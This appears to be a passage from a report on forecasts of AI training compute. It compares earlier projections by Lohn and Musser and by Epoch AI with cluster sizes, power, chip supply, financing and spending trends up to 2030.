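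Plans for 2028 may show a slowdown. Epoch AI projects that three sites will set new records that year, with 1.7 to 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, but each would have only about half of what the trend predicts. In a separate fit that includes all the planned sites, growth falls to 1.5 times a year. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because it comes from five planned sites whose dates and sizes may change. Even if the plans are accurate, the cause of the slowdown is unclear. Developers may be short of power, or they may prefer to divide their spending among several sites, especially if they can train one model across them.

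## Forecasts of future training compute and how they have fared

The compute used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2021 and 2026, although researchers warned in January 2022 that a slowdown was close. Later forecasters assumed growth near the actual rate, and by late 2026 their figures were roughly right or too low. Forecasts for 2030 are less certain because they depend on how long companies can keep raising their spending.

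### Two forecasts from 2022

In 2018 OpenAI researchers found that the compute used to train record-setting AI models doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how long that growth could last given cost, the supply of chips, and the difficulty of splitting a model among many chips.

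The cost estimates use the rental price of Google's TPU v3, about $450 for 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. At the end of 2021, the trend implied a training run of about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $450 million. The cost would pass $3.5 billion, the price of a large US fusion laboratory, in October 2022, and total US economic output in June 2026. If the compute available per dollar doubled every two years, the June 2026 date would move only to May 2027.

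For chips, they estimated that data centres received 35 million accelerators a year. If demand kept growing elevenfold a year, a single training run in December 2025 would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Their supply figure was probably about ten times too high, since Nvidia had about 80% of the market and, according to a report cited by Epoch AI, shipped 2.64 million data centre GPUs in 2022. But at that rate of growth, correcting a tenfold error in supply would bring the date forward by less than a year.

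Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so. They were right, as the largest models of 2021 took less than 10^24 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what the trend implied. Had the trend continued, training runs would have reached nearly 10^31 FLOP by September 2026, about 9,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

Lohn and Musser were also too pessimistic in expecting progress to depend much more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. The compute of the largest runs rose about 1,100-fold between Megatron-Turing NLG in October 2021 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about fourfold a year. Companies could afford that rate for much longer than elevenfold annual growth. At the TPU price Lohn and Musser used, GPT-6 Astra's run would have cost about $4.9 billion, somewhat more than the fusion laboratory.

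Epoch AI published its own projection in 2022, based on more than 100 notable models. In its data, training compute had doubled every six months since 2010, or quadrupled every year. The projection assumed that growth would gradually return to an older rate of doubling about every 20 months. Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to a scenario in which the fast growth could last about eight more years, 20% to one in which it could last 12, and 5% to one in which it could last 18. It then simulated 10,000 possible paths.

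Epoch AI's median projection for training compute was 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2025 (range 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26) and 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2030 (range 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^29). As of November 2024, the largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the median for 2025. Interpolating linearly between the two medians on a logarithmic scale gives 4–7 × 10^26 FLOP for September 2026, compared with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI called its figures projections rather than predictions, but they have been close so far.

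### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked, in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, whether fourfold growth was physically possible for the rest of the decade. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The analysis estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
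|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1 × 10^28 – 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1 × 10^29 – 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion – 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 – 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 – 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI's power estimate starts from Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, power would need to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

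A company could gather that much power from several sites. US data centres had about 40 gigawatts of capacity in 2024, and growth of 15% a year would bring that to about 90 by 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of this and gave 80% of its share to one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. The estimate ranges from 2 to 45 gigawatts because the growth rates and current capacity are uncertain.

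Distance between the sites would not be a serious obstacle. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, each weight update would be delayed by about 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run could have 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, that would allow about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Bandwidth matters more, because a single large switch from 2024 would limit a run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. But sites can use many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI thought the links could support at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

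Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity in 2024, from about 14,500 wafers a month to about 34,000, and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Capacity to make the chips themselves was less scarce, because two million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. In Epoch AI's middle estimate, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

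The data limit follows from the 6-FLOP rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × tokens² ÷ tokens per parameter

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, more than 30 times the largest known training set. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a training run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Images, audio and video might triple the supply, and developers can train on some text several times or generate more with existing models.

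### How the limits combine

A training run is limited by power, chips, data and latency all at once, so the lowest limit sets its maximum size. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for power across several sites is 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is also the size of run it concluded was likely to be feasible. The middle estimate for chips is 4.5 times higher, and the ranges for data and latency are centred higher still. Epoch AI therefore expected power to run short first and chips second.

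The ranges overlap, however, so chips or data could still be the tightest limit, which makes the combined limit somewhat lower than the limit for power alone. The limits also depend on shared assumptions. More efficient chips, for example, would raise the limits for both power and chips, so multiplying separate probabilities would understate the chance of a large run.

Run length is among the most important assumptions in these forecasts. A 5-gigawatt campus would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and in 90 days would reach only about 6 × 10^28. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that, on the current trend, runs could last a full year by about 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Developers are unlikely to go much beyond a year, because better methods would appear before the run finished. Once runs stop getting longer,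 growth in training compute would have to come entirely from the hardware, and the computing power used for the largest runs has grown only about 2.4-fold a year.

The ratio of tokens to parameters could matter even more. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay from 2025, cites experiments in which sparse models with one parameter in 32 active needed about six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense ones. Multiplying Meta's ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter by six gives 240. The data limit would then be 12 times lower, with its lower end falling from 6 × 10^28 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP, below every limit in the table. But 240 is an extrapolation from smaller runs, and a developer that lacked data could still train a larger model on less text than is ideal.

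### Power and chips since 2024

Electricity supply has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. The New Carlisle site passed 1 gigawatt of IT power by November 2026, reaching the low end of the range forecast for a single campus in 2030 about four years early. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI now tracks worldwide have 20.4 gigawatts of capacity, including cooling, and hold roughly 46% of the world's AI computing power. If the rest needs as much electricity per unit of computing power, the world total is about 44 gigawatts. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, so it may already have the 30 gigawatts for AI that the 2024 analysis expected by 2030. This comparison is rough because the 46% share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

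Chip supply has also grown quickly. In the 2024 analysis, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain at most a fifth of production, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total had tripled in a year. At that pace, the total would pass 100 million in mid-2027.

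Training runs have stayed close to the assumed trend. Fourfold annual growth from Meta's 2024 model would give about 8 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, slightly below the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The compute used in the largest run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from that estimate to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

### The forecast for June 2026

Pilz and colleagues extended their trends from xAI's Colossus in March 2025 to June of each year until 2030. The leading system in June 2026 was Colossus 2, and it was about twice as large as they had forecast. It came close to their figures for June 2027:

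| | Forecast for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 | Forecast for June 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents (16-bit) | 500,000 | About 1 million | 1 million |
| Chips | 300,000 | At least 440,000 | 500,000 |
| Power for the whole site | 600 megawatts | 1.1–1.3 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | Roughly $24 billion | $25 billion |

Two of the measured figures need conversion before they can be compared with the forecast by Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, but the forecast uses 16-bit arithmetic. A Blackwell chip is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so 440,000 of them equal about one million H100s. Epoch AI's power figure of 946 megawatts covers only IT equipment, while the forecast includes cooling and other losses, so the table adds 20% to 40% for these.

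The cost is the least certain figure. *Slowdown After 2028* puts a complete system at about $55,000 per Blackwell chip, or $24 billion for 440,000 chips. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website citing Epoch AI's data, put New Carlisle at $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts. Subtracting the cost of buildings, which Pilz and colleagues price separately at about $10 billion per gigawatt, would leave a similar $24 billion for hardware.

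The result depends on the date chosen. At the start of June, Meta's Prometheus still held the record, with 760,000 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.5 times the forecast.

Part of the error came from the method. The June 2026 figures correspond to one year of growth from March 2025, but the dates are 15 months apart. Pilz and colleagues also used growth rates for all leading systems, though they noted that company systems had grown faster. With the company rate and the full 15 months, the forecast would have been about 690,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining error is small compared with the uncertainty in such a trend.

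### From 2026 to 2030

Pilz and colleagues forecast that a system in June 2030 would have two million chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s. Its hardware would cost $200 billion and its buildings another $90 billion, and it would need 9 gigawatts of power.

They thought the chips would be available. If production grew by 1.3 to 2 times a year, manufacturers would make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so the system would need 1% to 27% of them. The range is wide partly because they were unsure of the starting production, which they put at 2 to 4.5 million chips a year.

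Because growth was fast in 2025 and 2026, reaching the level forecast for 2030 now requires slower growth than before. From the level of Colossus 2 in June 2026, computing power at the largest site would have to rise about 2.1-fold a year and electrical power about 1.7-fold. Planned sites are consistent with this for the next two years. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected 3.5 million H100-equivalents at Cedar Rapids in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. Pilz and colleagues had forecast 3 million for June 2028.

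Plans for individual sites can change a great deal, though. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have 5 million H100-equivalents by September 2027. In its June 2026 list, the site has 890,000 in February 2027 and does not expand further before the list ends in April 2028.

Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, is more sceptical about plans in general. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), it expects developers to build half of the proposed sites above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. That is probably too low even on its own assumptions, because it leaves out the power used at sites that developers build but that fall short of their planned power. The largest AI companies may also finish more of their projects than the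 average developer.

### Whether spending can keep growing

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis left open whether companies would pay for the largest possible training run. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that they cannot keep increasing spending at the recent pace unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success.

The argument starts from three generations of training systems. About 24,000 A100s trained GPT-4 in 2022, leading developers used about 100,000 H100s in 2024, and OpenAI's Abilene site would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. Across these systems, total 16-bit speed rises about 3.55-fold a year but performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold, so the cost of the leading system rises from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

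The essay describes $140 billion as barely plausible and $770 billion as out of reach without much more capable AI. If the cost of a system stopped rising after 2028, its speed would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. After rising about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, speed would take another 22 years to rise 2,000-fold again.

Readers of the essay objected that chip makers would cut their profit margins if demand stopped growing. The author estimated in reply that this could cut costs by at most 60%, which would shorten the 22 years needed for the second 2,000-fold increase by less than three. Another reader thought that improvements in chip production and performance could together still multiply computing power by about 1.56 a year instead of 1.4, which would reduce the time to 17 years. The exact rate is uncertain, but all these calculations imply much slower growth once spending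 levels off.

Analysts' forecasts of capital spending also level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies rising from $241 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. On average, analysts expect it to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then hardly grow until 2030. Such forecasts have been too low before. According to The Next Web (2026), the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

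The companies' own cash no longer covers this growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 for the group, in early 2027 for Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. The Next Web reported in October 2026 (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*) that Alphabet and Meta already had negative free cash flow, earlier than the trends implied.

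All five companies could report rising profits while spending more cash than they took in, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But the companies still need outside money. According to The Decoder, Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon sold bonds.

AI developers have much less cash than these companies, but lenders have financed them too. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's data centre programme. When Anthropic announced the programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

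About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPUs, has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the protected debt and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, and Google supports the rent payments.

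Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic's case supports this for the near term, since lenders committed much of the money before its revenue rose to more than $47 billion a year. It is weaker evidence about later years, because most of the debt depends on suppliers that also earn money from the equipment, so a fall in demand for AI could hurt Anthropic and its guarantors together.

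Investors became more cautious that autumn. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) linked a sharp fall in technology shares to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

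Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and nervous lenders may ask for higher interest. The effect on clusters would be delayed, because companies have already financed many of the sites due to open in 2027. Anthropic's lenders, for example, release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. A lasting fall in share prices would matter more for sites planned for 2028 and later, when *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that growth in spending will end.

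Even if markets don't fall, AI spending cannot double every year for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, because it is becoming large compared with the economy. Epoch AI estimated in May that it would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of US economic output. Lohn and Musser had used the Apollo programme, at 2.2% of output, as an extreme comparison for the cost of one model, whereas current spending covers many models and their users.

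### One site, one company and one run

Forecasts often treat the capacity of the largest site, the capacity of a whole company and the compute of one training run as if they were the same. They differ widely in size:

| What is measured | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One site | New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 470,000 H100-equivalents |
| One company | OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100-equivalents |
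| All AI chips in operation | World, end of 2025 | 12–16 million H100-equivalents |
| One training run | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The figures for OpenAI and the world come from Epoch AI. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these to H100-equivalents based on the chips OpenAI probably used, so the result is tentative.

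Site and company capacity are rates, while the size of a training run is a total that also depends on how many of the chips the developer uses and for how long. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's training run used less than 5% of that. The rest was available for users, experiments and other models, or stood idle for part of the time.

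A large site is not proof that a large training run has taken place. *Slowdown After 2028* calculated that Abilene could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The site reached about one million H100-equivalents in November 2026, as the essay had expected, but the largest known run of that year used less than a quarter of the calculated FLOP. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months before Abilene reached that size, so it could not have used the whole site to train the model.

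The owner of a site may not be its main user. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used less than half of that. Google's cloud customers and its other products used the rest.

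OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the chips in operation at the end of that year. If their share is 20% and their computing power keeps growing fourfold a year while the total triples, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could not grow much faster than world chip production. Their largest training runs could still grow for a time if each company used a larger share of its chips for a single model.

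### Competition for the same chips

Developers use the same accelerators to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that the developer of the largest run would use 80% of its chips for training. It reasoned that a developer should use about as much compute to run a model as to train it. If each new model takes four times as much training compute as the last, the developer uses four units to train the next model for each unit it uses to run the current one, so training takes 80% of the total.

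The 80% figure depends on each new model continuing to take four times as much compute as the last. If each took only twice as much, the same reasoning would give 67%. Demand from users can also grow faster than the rule allows. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic had too few servers for its paying customers, who faced usage limits and outages. Developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too little, they must turn customers away or take chips from research and training.

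If a developer gave training 40% of its chips instead of 80%, the largest run that its power or chips allowed would be half as large. That change is small compared with the hundredfold range for power across several sites. Inference also brings in revenue that pays for new chips, so strong demand for it can slow the next training run but make later ones larger.

Reinforcement learning is a third use, and like inference, it often leaves chips waiting for memory. Developers can run some of it on chips that are idle when user demand is low, but those chips are then unavailable for pretraining.

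How much compute reinforcement learning will take is hard to forecast. In 2025, *Slowdown After 2028* found no public evidence that reinforcement learning helped much beyond a modest amount of training. The essay cited tests in which the original model overtook the trained one once both were allowed enough attempts, from 8 to 400 depending on the task. Those experiments ran for only 150 to 450 training steps. Developers have since used reinforcement learning on a large scale, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

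Forecasts based on chip numbers would become less reliable if reinforcement learning took up a larger share of chip time. If a developer used half of a run's chip time for pretraining at 40% utilisation and half for reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would perform only 62.5% of the FLOP that a forecaster would calculate by assuming 40% throughout.
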